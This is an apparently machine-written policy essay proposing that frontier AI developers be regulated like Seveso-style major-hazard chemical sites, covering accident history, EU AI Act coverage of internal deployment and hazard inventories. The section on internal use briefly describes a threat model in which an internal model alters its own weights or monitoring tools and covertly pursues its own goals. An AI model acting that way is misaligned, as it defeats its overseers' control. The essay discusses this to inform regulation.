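# Regulating frontier AI developers as major-hazard industrial sites

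## Chemical accidents, the laws that followed, and the work inside AI developers

Major-hazard regulation imposes safety duties on a site because of the quantity of dangerous material it holds or handles. It covers chemical works, refineries, fuel depots and warehouses. The main examples are the European Union's Seveso directives, the United Kingdom's COMAH regulations and two American regimes, one for workplaces and one for the communities around them. The duties are much the same whether a company sells the material, uses it to make something else or stores it for years.

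Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also hold powerful models that they have not sold. They use new models internally for months before customers see them, and increasingly use them to build the next ones. Duties under product-safety law begin late in this process, when a company sells, supplies or puts a product into service. Some writers on AI policy have therefore started to look at how chemical plants are regulated.

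### Seveso and the European directives

Shortly after midday on 10 July 1976, a relief valve opened on a reactor at a small chemical plant north of Milan. Operators had stopped a batch before its last step because Italian law required the plant to shut for the weekend. With the stirrer off, heat built up in the top layer of the mixture, and about seven hours later the reaction ran out of control. Some six tonnes of chemicals settled over 18 square kilometres, most heavily in the town of Seveso. The cloud carried perhaps 15 to 30 kilograms of dioxin, a highly toxic compound that the process normally produces only in traces. Nobody died, according to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012), but hundreds of residents developed a disfiguring skin disease, and by 1978 the authorities had culled more than 80,000 animals. People nearby had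 not known what the factory made, and its owner took at least a week to admit publicly that dioxin had escaped.

The dioxin was a by-product that formed in quantity only because the batch overheated, so a law regulating the factory's products would not have covered it.

Seveso was one of several reasons for a European law. Accidents at Flixborough in England (1974), Beek in the Netherlands (1975) and Velbert in Germany (1979) had also exposed weak controls, and the British, Dutch and Italian governments were all preparing laws of their own. So that companies would face comparable procedures in every member state, the European Commission proposed a directive, a law that each country must write into its own legislation. A British advisory committee had recommended much the same system in September 1976, with sites notifying the authorities of their dangerous substances and drawing up hazard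 surveys. During the negotiations, France held out for 18 months against duties towards neighbouring countries, fearing that such duties might one day extend to its nuclear power stations. Britain backed the plan but disliked the word "environment" and wanted the law to cover only substances that harm people directly.

The first Seveso directive dates from 24 June 1982, and later accidents led Europe to widen it. In December 1984 methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, killing at least 3,000 people by the Institute's count and making tens of thousands ill. Europe responded in 1987 by adding some substances to the directive's list and lowering the thresholds for others. In November 1986 chemicals from a Sandoz plant at Basle spilled into the Rhine, and an amendment in 1988 extended the directive to more warehouses, which store chemicals but don't make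 them.

The Commission then reviewed the whole scheme, including 130 major accidents since 1982, and concluded that 95 per cent of them were preventable with existing knowledge and proper management. The review led to the second directive, the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), which opened safety reports to the public and allowed authorities to prohibit operation where a report was missing or deficient. In a safety report, the operator, the company running the site, shows that it has identified and controlled its major-accident hazards. The 95 per cent figure deserves some caution because it comes from the memorandum in which the Commission argued for its proposal. Still, if it is even roughly right, regulators could improve safety a great deal by making companies apply what engineers already knew. It is much less clear whether AI developers have comparable knowledge to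 apply.

A cyanide spill in Romania, a fireworks disaster in the Netherlands and an explosion at a French fertiliser plant in 2000 and 2001 led the European Union to lower the thresholds again in 2003. The third and current directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU* (European Union, 2012), is usually called Seveso III. It kept the structure, matched the list of substances to a new European system for classifying chemicals and strengthened the public's right to information. It now covers more than 11,000 installations, which together had fewer than 22 major accidents a year on average from 2019 to 2022, according to the European Commission (2025).

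Britain implemented the second directive through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999 (COMAH), and replaced them with a 2015 version for Seveso III. The regulations stayed in force after Britain left the EU. They apply mainly to the chemical industry but also to some storage businesses, explosives sites and nuclear sites, according to *Introduction to Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH)* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE enforces COMAH jointly with the environment agency for each part of Great Britain, except at nuclear sites, where the nuclear regulator takes HSE's place. Together, these regulators form the competent authority, the public body that receives notifications and reports, inspects sites and can stop operations.

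### Bhopal and the two American rules

Bhopal alarmed American regulators too, and accidents at home followed, including an October 1989 disaster at a Phillips Petroleum plant in Pasadena, Texas, that killed 23 people and injured 132. In July 1990 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, proposed a standard for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. Four months later Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Section 304 ordered the Secretary of Labor to issue a standard to prevent chemical releases that could threaten employees. It listed fourteen things the standard had to contain, including written procedures for managing change and an investigation of every incident that caused, or could have caused, a major workplace accident.

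OSHA published the final standard, called process safety management, on 24 February 1992. According to OSHA's employer guide *Process Safety Management* (2000), the standard covers more than 130 toxic and reactive chemicals, each above a listed quantity, and flammable liquids and gases in quantities of 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. Its central requirement is the process hazard analysis, in which a team works systematically through what could go wrong in a process and what safeguards would prevent a release. The team must include someone with experience of that process, and the employer must redo the analysis at least every five years.

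The same Act made the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responsible for accident risks outside the site. The agency published a list of regulated substances in 1994 and its Risk Management Program rule in 1996, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). A company must work out the worst release its site could suffer, run a prevention programme and coordinate with local emergency services. It must also send the agency a summary called a risk management plan, which it resubmits every five years and the public can consult, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule Overview*. The rule has three levels of requirements. The lightest is open only to processes that have had no accident with effects off the site in five years and whose worst-case release would reach no public places such as schools or hospitals. The heaviest requires a prevention programme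 nearly identical to OSHA's.

American administrations have since disagreed about the details. The EPA tightened the rule in 2017, withdrew most of the new prevention duties in 2019 and expanded the rule again in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to cut the rule back, with estimated savings to industry of about $235 million to $242 million a year. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), dated August, said the final version was still expected later that year. Throughout these changes, the rule has covered facilities that hold more than the threshold quantity of a listed substance in a process.

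### The common trigger, and whom each law protects

All four regimes apply based on what a site possesses. OSHA's definition of a process covers using, storing, manufacturing, handling or moving a chemical on site. COMAH applies to sites that keep or use the threshold quantities. Seveso III is the most explicit. Its definition of storage includes "depositing in safe custody or keeping in stock", and the dangerous substances it covers include by-products, residues and intermediates. An operator must even count substances that could foreseeably form if it lost control of a process, as happened with dioxin at Seveso. The qualifying quantity is the amount at or above which a site falls under the law or moves to a stricter tier.

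The laws differ in whom they protect. OSHA's standard protects employees and asks employers to estimate only the effects in the workplace. The EPA's programme, Seveso and COMAH also protect the public and the environment, so they involve emergency services, neighbours and, in Europe, planning authorities. The wider scope looks like the better starting point for AI, because a company's staff work closest to its models but would probably not be the main victims if a model escaped control or someone stole it. An AI law might still borrow OSHA's requirement that employers consult workers on the hazard analysis and let them see it, including any trade secrets, since an AI company's employees may be the only people outside management who know what is running.

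### What happens inside a frontier developer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier developers. Their models are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers. To train a model, the developer has it make predictions about vast amounts of text, code and other data, measures how wrong each prediction was, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting numbers are called the model weights.

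Weights are files, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model, change it or pass it on. An ordinary customer only sends requests to machines that the developer controls, and the developer can close the customer's account. It cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights, which works as well as the original.

An unreleased model is one that has finished training but that outsiders cannot yet use. A developer's use of its own models within the company is called internal use, or internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is the fullest early treatment of the subject. Its clearest case is GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for about six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and kept it from the public until early 2024. An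 Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is limited, since companies publish little about what they run internally. A long wait also doesn't always mean that something is wrong. OpenAI used the time with Voice Engine partly for safety research and designing safeguards, as a regulator would want.

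Developers also have reasons to keep models internal that have less to do with caution. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and a model that can do part of their work may be worth more to its owner when used internally than when sold. Rivals can also learn from a released model. Stix and colleagues argue that a company far enough ahead might stop releasing its best systems and use them only to extend its lead. Safe Superintelligence was founded with the plan of having a single product, a safe superintelligence, which implies that it would not release anything it builds before then.

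Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test other AI systems. In the version that Stix and colleagues describe, several models together propose ideas, write the code to test them, run the experiments and merge the successful changes into the company's codebase. Some of this was already happening when they wrote. In 2024, Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers.

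To do this work, a model needs permissions that no customer's chatbot has, including access to confidential code and large amounts of computing power. Unless someone limits its access, it could also end up able to alter its own weights, its successor's training or the tools meant to monitor it. The model may also have fewer restraints. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, but for research they keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with whatever the user asks. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is inference and that no public evidence showed what access internal systems had. Their main worry is loss of control, in which a company unknowingly hands its research over to a model that is covertly pursuing its own goals. They also fear that a company could build up great economic or political power without outsiders knowing.

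### Hazard and risk

Chemical law distinguishes hazard from risk. Article 3 of Seveso III defines a hazard as "the intrinsic property of a dangerous substance or physical situation" that could damage human health or the environment, and a risk as "the likelihood of a specific effect occurring" within a given period or in given circumstances. Chlorine is equally toxic in a sound tank and a corroded one, so the hazard is the same, but the corroded tank carries the greater risk. Broadly, the law uses hazard to decide which sites it covers and then requires the operator to reduce the risk. An operator with an excellent safety record therefore still has to notify the authority of the dangerous substances it holds.

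If the industrial distinction between hazard and risk is applied to AI, a model's ability to break into computer systems would be a hazard, even while its weights sit unused on a disk. The risk would depend on who can run the model, which networks it can reach and whether anyone is monitoring its use. By these definitions, an unreleased model can be as hazardous as a released one, and internal use can raise or lower the risk.

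The Seveso definition of a hazard fits AI models imperfectly in two ways. First, chemists can measure a substance's toxicity before it reaches the site, but developers often discover what a model can do by using it, and a test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove there is none. Second, a tank is separate from the chlorine inside it, while training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the model's weights. The definition does not settle whether the public version and a helpful-only version without this training are one hazard under different controls or two hazards.

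### The question and the sources

Could a Seveso-style law require a frontier developer to list its powerful models, released or not, and the research it has delegated to them, and to show a public authority that it has the dangers under control? Stix and colleagues looked to other industries for lessons, but they focused mostly on biological agents, new chemical substances and new pesticides rather than major-hazard sites, and they addressed their recommendations to companies.

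The chemical laws, regulators' guidance and official evaluations show how site regulation works and give some evidence of its results, though they were written without AI in mind. Existing AI laws and developers' published reports show how much information about internal use already reaches the authorities. Accident investigations in both industries show what went wrong. The comparison between the industries appears in short commentaries and in work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Nobody appears to have published a full draft of a law that would regulate AI developers as major-hazard sites. For instance, there is no agreed unit for a qualifying quantity of AI models, so anyone who wants to set one has to work it out from the chemical rules and then check it against what developers do.

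## Products, companies and sites: what a law attaches its duties to

Every regulatory law needs a trigger, the fact that makes its duties apply. The choice of trigger determines when the duties start, who bears them and how a company might arrange its affairs to avoid them.

Product-safety law uses a supply trigger, under which duties begin when a company sells a product, gives it away or puts it into service. Under an entity trigger, duties begin when a company has some listed feature, such as yearly spending above a limit, whatever it makes. Under a site trigger, they begin when a hazard is present, at or above its qualifying quantity, in a place an operator controls. If a firm makes a toxic solvent, the supply trigger applies when the first drum goes to a customer, the entity trigger when the firm's turnover passes a set limit, and the site trigger when the tank behind the factory holds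 the qualifying quantity. A firm that uses all its solvent in its own workshops might never meet the supply trigger, depending on how the law treats a company that supplies itself.

That question sounds dull, but the reach of Europe's main AI law into the companies that build AI depends on it.

### A product law for AI

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, cites legal scholars who trace the Act to classic European product-safety law, and the Act's procedures fit that description. Companies must put some AI systems through a conformity assessment before selling them, market surveillance authorities check the systems afterwards, and regulators can order a recall. The Act's main legal basis is the treaty article on the single market, whereas Seveso III is based on the article on the environment.

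Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that product law assumes a company develops a product before deploying it, the risk comes from use by outsiders, and duties start at market entry. These assumptions hold well enough for ordinary products such as toasters, but a frontier developer can use a model to work on its successor long before anyone outside the company has used either model.

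### Whether internal use counts as supply

Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, does not mention internal use. Pistillo, who also worked on the Apollo Research primer, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers such use and looks for ways it could. The most direct is that the Act applies to providers "putting into service" AI systems, which Article 3(11) defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and then markets it or puts it into service, wherever they are based. An American developer that gives its engineers in Dublin a new internal coding tool would therefore seem to be covered.

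Pistillo also tries a broad reading of "placing on the market", which the Act defines as a first supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. Other European rules treat use in a company's own business as commercial, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a model used for internal processes as an example. Pistillo admits that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words. The reading would also leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

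The remaining routes depend on where people are. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the Union, meaning anyone there who uses an AI system under their own authority. The Dublin office might therefore count as a deployer too. Article 2(1)(c) covers companies outside the Union when people in the Union use a system's output.

The Act treats AI models separately from AI systems, which combine a model with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Article 2(1)(a) mentions "putting into service" only for systems. For general-purpose models, the broad kind that frontier developers build, it mentions only "placing on the market". The duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks attach to models. The heavy duties on systems apply to listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification and the administration of justice, and AI research isn't on the list. If the Act covered an internal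 research system but not the model inside it, the developer would therefore have few duties.

Pistillo answers with Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of a European law, guide how courts read its articles but can't override them. A model can't do much research without access to code, computing power and tools, so almost every model in serious internal use will be part of a system. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would oddly make the Act cover a company's internal use of weak, specialised AI but leave out its most capable models.

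This is a good argument, but another sentence in Recital 97 weakens it. It says the duties for models should not apply where a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes the sentence in a footnote but doesn't address it in the main argument. A developer whose model writes code for the next commercial release would struggle to claim this exemption, since the work feeds directly into a product. A company that trained powerful models for years and sold nothing would have a better claim, so on this reading the Act is least certain to cover developers that keep their models to themselves.

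### The research and testing exceptions

Article 2(6) exempts from the Act any system or model that a company has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this exception is much too narrow to cover all automated AI research. The word "sole" excludes anything with a second purpose, and Recital 25 keeps other AI systems under the Act even when researchers use them. The same recital treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research.

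The Act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on registering and restricting chemicals. REACH gives lighter treatment to scientific research, which it defines as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Developing a product or scaling up a process in a pilot plant falls into a separate category. Pistillo takes two tests from this, scale and purpose. Deliberately training small models to misbehave, in order to study the misbehaviour, would count as scientific research on both tests. Work on getting more performance from the company's chips, or on fixing the training method for its next model, would count as product research.

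Neither scale nor purpose is a secure test of scientific research. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and European data-protection law doesn't use scale to define research. Purpose can change later, since a developer might build a model purely to work out a new learning method and then base its next product on that method. Article 2(6) also exempts "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo notes that the word "or" makes the exemption unclear when a general-purpose model sits inside a system that a company built only for research. If the system is exempt, it is unclear whether the model still counts as placed on the market, because the argument from Recital 97 depends on the system.

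Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or enters service. Pistillo reads this as covering the time before any deployment, including internal deployment, which makes it consistent with Article 2(1). The scope of the exemption is unclear, but it could include all the work before deployment, from the first experiments to the final adjustments. Providers of models the Act covers must assess risks over the model's whole life, including before release, so a model on its way to market isn't entirely exempt. But that duty depends on the model being placed on the market, which may never happen.

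The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of simplifications, but left Article 2(1), 2(6) and 2(8) and the definitions of placing on the market and putting into service unchanged. The regulation changed the rules in Article 2 on products under other safety laws and on personal data, added a paragraph on overlapping requirements and rewrote the definition of a safety component. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole charge of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, including cases where the provider is also the deployer. A developer running its own system fits that description, but so does a company using a product it already sells, so the new wording gives Pistillo at most weak support.

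The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness, so a case may eventually settle whether the Act covers internal systems. Some writers already claim more than the evidence supports. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI systems while they run, credits Pistillo with establishing that the Act covers internal systems with only narrow exceptions, but Pistillo concludes only that it arguably does.

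### Three gaps in the newer laws

Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act and its code of practice with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in how these texts handle internal use. Their account of the European scope rules relies on Pistillo, so it doesn't confirm Pistillo's reading independently.

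California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. New York's law also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The Senate bill would place duties on every developer of advanced AI, but it would define deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment could never apply to a model that the developer never released.

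Another gap concerns how often models change. Released models tend to come in stable versions because customers dislike sudden changes, but a company can adjust an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains on its own code, connects to new tools and builds into new workflows throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, though no single change seemed large enough to report. One assessed system can also branch into several variants. Companies mostly decide for themselves which changes count as material.

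The last gap is information, because the public can see a released product and complain about it but cannot see an internal system. The Senate bill would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but only from companies they already knew to ask. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because regulators need the information to show that they have the authority to get it. Under New York's registration requirement, officials learn which companies exist but not which systems those companies run internally.

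Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. They concede that regulators would struggle to check such criteria without trusting the company. A mechanical limit, such as one on total computing use, would be easier to verify but might be a poor measure of the danger.

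### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching duties to the developer itself, mainly as an alternative to regulating individual models. Model-based rules usually apply above a training-compute threshold, which goes out of date as methods change. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse in one respect, because a company could stay outside the law by not testing for them. Losing those tests would be serious while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these models.

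They also object to regulating uses. A Texas bill from 2025 would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans and other services. Under its broad definition of a decision, they argue, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media. And if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can do little about it.

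Ball and Ramakrishnan consider banks and insurers a better precedent for regulating frontier AI than medicines. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a sound financial product can suddenly become risky if the bank behind it fails. They see frontier AI as closer to the financial product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on how the company is run. As an illustration, they draft a trigger that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They estimate that between five and ten American firms work at the frontier.

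A law that attaches its duties to companies can cover some dangers that don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method and build its own models with it. An insider might sabotage safety systems, or a developer might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such things. A capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons might become dangerous when used with a weaker model that has it. The law also doesn't need to define a "new model", which is hard because developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. It could require a covered company to disclose at regular intervals what dangerous abilities it has found in anything it trains, stores or deploys.

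Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to entity-based rules. The first is that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid them. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They are more worried that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier, and they admit they have no good answer to this. They think entity-based rules would still be necessary in that case, but not sufficient.

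The trigger does not determine what the company must then do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from disclosure, the lightest, to something like nuclear regulation, with a licence for each site and constant inspection, but endorse none of them. A lawmaker could therefore select companies by their spending and still impose duties drawn from site regulation.

### The argument for a site trigger

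None of these authors argues for a site trigger, but their work supplies most of the premises for one. Powerful models can cause serious harm before a developer supplies them to anyone, and it is uncertain whether product law covers that harm. A duty that begins when a model is present at a site would cover it, and no simpler change would work as well. If all four claims are true, lawmakers have a reason to regulate the site.

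The claim that a model can cause harm before it is supplied is the easiest to accept in principle, since internal systems can have wide permissions and few restraints, and a thief can use stolen weights whether or not the developer planned to sell the model. The likelihood of such harm is a matter of judgement, but chemical law covers sites without requiring a settled probability.

It is uncertain whether the AI Act's product rules cover models in internal use, and Article 2(8) probably excludes models that nobody has yet put to use. The American state laws are clearer that internal use matters but vaguer about how much use is enough to trigger their duties.

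A sceptic could reasonably question the claim that no simpler change would do. The European Union could amend Article 2(1) to state that the Act covers internal use, and remove the sentence in Recital 97 about purely internal processes. This would take far less work than creating a new regime. But the Act would still not cover a finished model in storage, and it would still be hard to say when internal use begins, because a model can pass gradually from experiment to daily work. The amendment is the better policy if serious danger starts only with regular internal use, but there are reasons to think it starts earlier, which would strengthen the case for a site trigger. Developers now train models partly by having them carry out tasks with real software, so a model can act before it is finished, and a thief has no reason to wait until a model is deployed to steal it.

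Whether presence would reach the harm depends on writing the trigger well. Three cases show where it would work and where it wouldn't.

If a company uses a model only for research, its duties under the AI Act depend on what kind of company it is. A commercial developer would probably fall outside the Act's scientific exception, but a company with nothing to sell might escape through Recital 97. The entity trigger covers either company if it spends enough. A site trigger modelled on chemical safety law would cover both, whatever the model's purpose. Article 2(2) of the European Union's Seveso III directive excludes transport, mining and landfill, among other things, but not research, so a laboratory that holds enough of a dangerous substance counts as an establishment.

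Suppose someone steals a finished model's weights from storage before the company has begun to use the model. The AI Act probably wouldn't have applied at the time of the theft. The entity trigger would have, and so would a site trigger, since Seveso covers substances in storage. But the directive defines a major accident as an event such as a fire, explosion or large emission that results from uncontrolled developments while the site is operating. A quiet theft that leads to harm months later in another country hardly fits that definition. An AI version would need to count the loss of a copy as an accident in itself. Checking the stock could reveal a theft of chlorine, but it wouldn't reveal that weights had been copied, because the original would still be there.

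The hardest case is a model that a developer runs in a rented data centre abroad, which the AI Act handles comparatively well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) stresses that the Act reaches providers wherever they are based if they sell into the European market or if people in the Union use what their AI produces. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that automates its AI research overseas and shares the results with European staff, who then use them. However, the relevant article of the Act mentions systems, not models, and nobody yet knows how courts will read "in the Union". Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office's inspectors may enter business premises only inside the Union.

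A site trigger would do worse, because a data centre in another country falls under that country's law, if there is one. A refinery can also move to a country with looser rules, but that takes years, while a company can copy a model to another continent in hours or days. Of the three triggers, the entity trigger handles this best, at least in any country where the developer has an office or customers to lose. A site law in the United States, where several of the largest developers are, would matter far more than one in a country that only hosts some of their servers.

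### Whether an AI developer has a site

Under Seveso III, an establishment is the entire area that one operator controls, including shared infrastructure, if at least one installation there contains dangerous substances. An installation is a technical unit within the establishment that produces, uses, handles or stores those substances, together with the pipes, tools, private railway sidings and loading quays it needs. The operator is whoever runs the site, and national law may also include anyone to whom the owner has delegated decisive power over how the site works.

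A chemical company fits these definitions because the hazard, the equipment and the person in charge are normally in one place. A frontier developer may rent its computing from a cloud company, keep its offices in another city and employ engineers who work from home. Contractors pose the least difficulty because the directive already addresses them. Its recitals call on member states to make operators account for subcontracting in their safety reports and emergency plans. Remote staff are manageable too. An engineer at home sends instructions to a model in a data centre, so the weights don't move, and the engineer's access can count as part of the site's infrastructure, much like a control room some distance from the plant.

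Cloud computing is a harder case because it divides control. The cloud company controls the building, the power and the physical machines, while the developer decides which model runs, what it can reach and who may use it. At a terminal that stores fuel for other firms, the natural operator is the company that runs the terminal. By that analogy, the cloud company would have to write the safety report, though it may not know what its customer is running. The provision on delegated power offers a solution, because it lets the law place the operator's duties on whoever makes the technical decisions. That would usually be the developer, with the cloud company responsible for physical security and for letting inspectors in.

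Seveso counts quantities establishment by establishment. A firm that splits its solvent between two distant warehouses may bring both below the threshold, which is reasonable because the worst possible fire at either is now smaller. Copying a model has the opposite effect, because a developer that keeps the same weights in five data centres has five places from which a thief could take the whole model, and each copy is as capable as the original. A rule that added up quantities at each address would not account for this, while one that treated every copy as a separate establishment would produce five nearly identical safety reports. A model on general release may run in dozens of places at once.

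Nobody appears to have drafted a definition that deals with this. An adaptation of Article 3 might define the establishment as every place, owned or rented, where one operator stores or runs a complete copy of a listed model's weights, along with the systems that can reach those weights. The operator would file a single report covering all the locations and keep an up-to-date register of them. Seveso's notification must give the establishment's full address, but a fixed address is of little use to an inspector if the developer can move its work between data centres overnight.

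Some of the directive's other provisions would need similar treatment. Article 9 requires operators of neighbouring establishments to exchange information where an accident at one could set off an accident at the next. For AI, the neighbours that matter would be the ones on the same network or with the same passwords, wherever they are. The directive's exclusion of transport by road, rail, water and air, and of pipelines between sites, is a more serious problem. Its recitals justify leaving out some activities only where other laws provide an equivalent level of safety. No comparable body of law covers moving model weights between data centres, when they may be most exposed, so an AI law that copied the exclusion would leave those transfers uncovered.

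The military exclusion needs care for the same reason. Seveso III excludes places, namely military establishments, installations and storage facilities. The AI Act excludes systems meant exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. If a developer supplied the same model to businesses and to an army, the Seveso approach would exempt the copy on the military base but still cover the developer's own copy. A purpose test would have the same effect for a shared model, but a developer could try to avoid the law by training a separate version for defence work and keeping it on the same machines as everything else. The place-based exclusion is safer for a hazard that can escape from either version.

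### What presence adds to company size

If a law defines an establishment by control over copies, the site trigger becomes much closer to the entity trigger. The two would often cover the same few companies, and a lawmaker could fairly ask why both are needed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity trigger and a rule based on possession give different results when a company holds a dangerous model but spends too little on research to meet the trigger. A firm that has never spent $1 billion on research might buy a powerful model from a failing developer, receive a copy as a partner or steal one. The entity trigger wouldn't cover that firm, but a possession rule would. A failing developer that stopped its research but kept the weights on a server would also drop out of the entity trigger after a year or so, even though the files were as dangerous as before and probably fewer people were guarding them.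 Under Seveso, by contrast, an operator must tell the authority before it permanently closes or decommissions a site.

Presence also gives an inspector something definite to check. A regulator can use spending to decide which company to visit, and a list of models, with their locations and the changes since the last visit, to know what to look for there. A missing entry is a clear breach. Seveso operators must report significant changes in what they hold before making them. A similar rule for AI developers would also help with Kwon and Casper's problem of systems that change between assessments, provided someone can define a significant change to a model.

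The main weakness of a site trigger is that it depends on an inventory of models, so it has nearly every difficulty that Ball and Ramakrishnan find in regulating models. Someone must decide when an adjusted model becomes a new entry and which abilities make a model dangerous enough to list. A developer that wants to avoid coverage has a reason not to test for those abilities. The entity trigger avoids these problems and also covers stolen training methods and poor internal governance, which a list of models would leave out.

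It would probably be better to use spending and possession together. The law would cover developers based on their spending, so that none could escape it by failing to look for dangerous abilities. It would then require them to test and list their models, and this inventory would determine how heavy each developer's duties were. Possession would be a separate trigger only for others who knowingly held a listed model, such as a buyer or a partner.

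## What a hazard inventory counts, and what an AI developer could count

Lawmakers must decide what a hazard inventory counts before they can use it to determine how heavy a developer's duties are. Chemical regulators can weigh what they regulate, but weight alone is a poor measure of danger. Ten tonnes of chlorine can poison a town, while ten tonnes of petrol is less than one road tanker holds. The Seveso list therefore converts tonnes of different substances to a common scale. An AI list would need a similar conversion, but there is far less agreement about what makes one model more dangerous than another.

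### How Annex I works

Part 1 of Annex I to the European Union's Seveso III directive sorts substances into 21 categories, such as flammable gases, under the headings of health, physical, environmental and other hazards. Part 2 has 48 entries for particular substances, which take priority over the categories. For example, the flammable gas category starts at 10 tonnes, but hydrogen's own entry starts at 5 tonnes.

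Most entries have two qualifying quantities. A site that reaches the smaller one belongs to the lower tier, where the operator must notify the authority and write a policy for preventing major accidents. A site that reaches the larger one belongs to the upper tier, where the operator must also produce a safety report and an emergency plan.

| Entry in Annex I | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
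|---|---|---|
| Petrol and other petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Flammable gases (category) | 10 | 50 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The directive gives no formula for these figures. The upper figure is ten times the lower one for petrol but only two and a half times for chlorine, so the figures look like separate judgements about each substance. A few entries have a single, very low figure, such as 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal, and one kilogram for dioxins. The cloud at Seveso carried perhaps 15 to 30 kilograms of dioxin. The directive also weights each dioxin by its toxicity, so one kilogram of the most toxic counts the same as about 3.3 tonnes of the least toxic on the list.

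The summation rule in Note 4 prevents an operator from avoiding the directive by holding many substances, each slightly below its qualifying quantity. Where no single substance reaches its qualifying quantity, the operator divides the amount of each one by that quantity and adds up the fractions. If the total is 1 or more, the directive applies.

Suppose a site keeps 8 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia, both below their lower-tier figures of 10 and 50 tonnes. The sum is 8/10 + 30/50, or 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the site belongs to the lower tier. With the upper-tier figures, the sum is 8/25 + 30/200, or 0.32 + 0.15 = 0.47, so the site does not need a safety report.

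Operators keep separate totals for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the directive applies if any one of them reaches 1. Chlorine and ammonia both count toward the health total because they are toxic to breathe. A site with 4 tonnes of hydrogen and 20 tonnes of liquefied hydrogen chloride holds 0.8 of the lower-tier figure for each. But hydrogen counts only toward the physical total, because it is flammable, and hydrogen chloride only toward the health total, because it is toxic. Neither total reaches 1, so the directive doesn't apply. The rule treats a fire and a toxic cloud as separate accidents, which is only roughly true, since a fire can burst a nearby tank.

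An operator leaves a substance out of the sum if the amount on site is at or below 2 per cent of its qualifying quantity, or 200 kilograms for chlorine, and is located where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

### Substances that have not arrived, and substances that should leave

A hazard inventory counts the largest amount of a substance present, or likely to be present, at any one time, so a half-empty tank is counted at its expected peak. The definition of presence includes anticipated substances and those that could form during a loss of control. A company building a new works must notify the authority a reasonable time before construction or operation starts, while the tanks are still empty.

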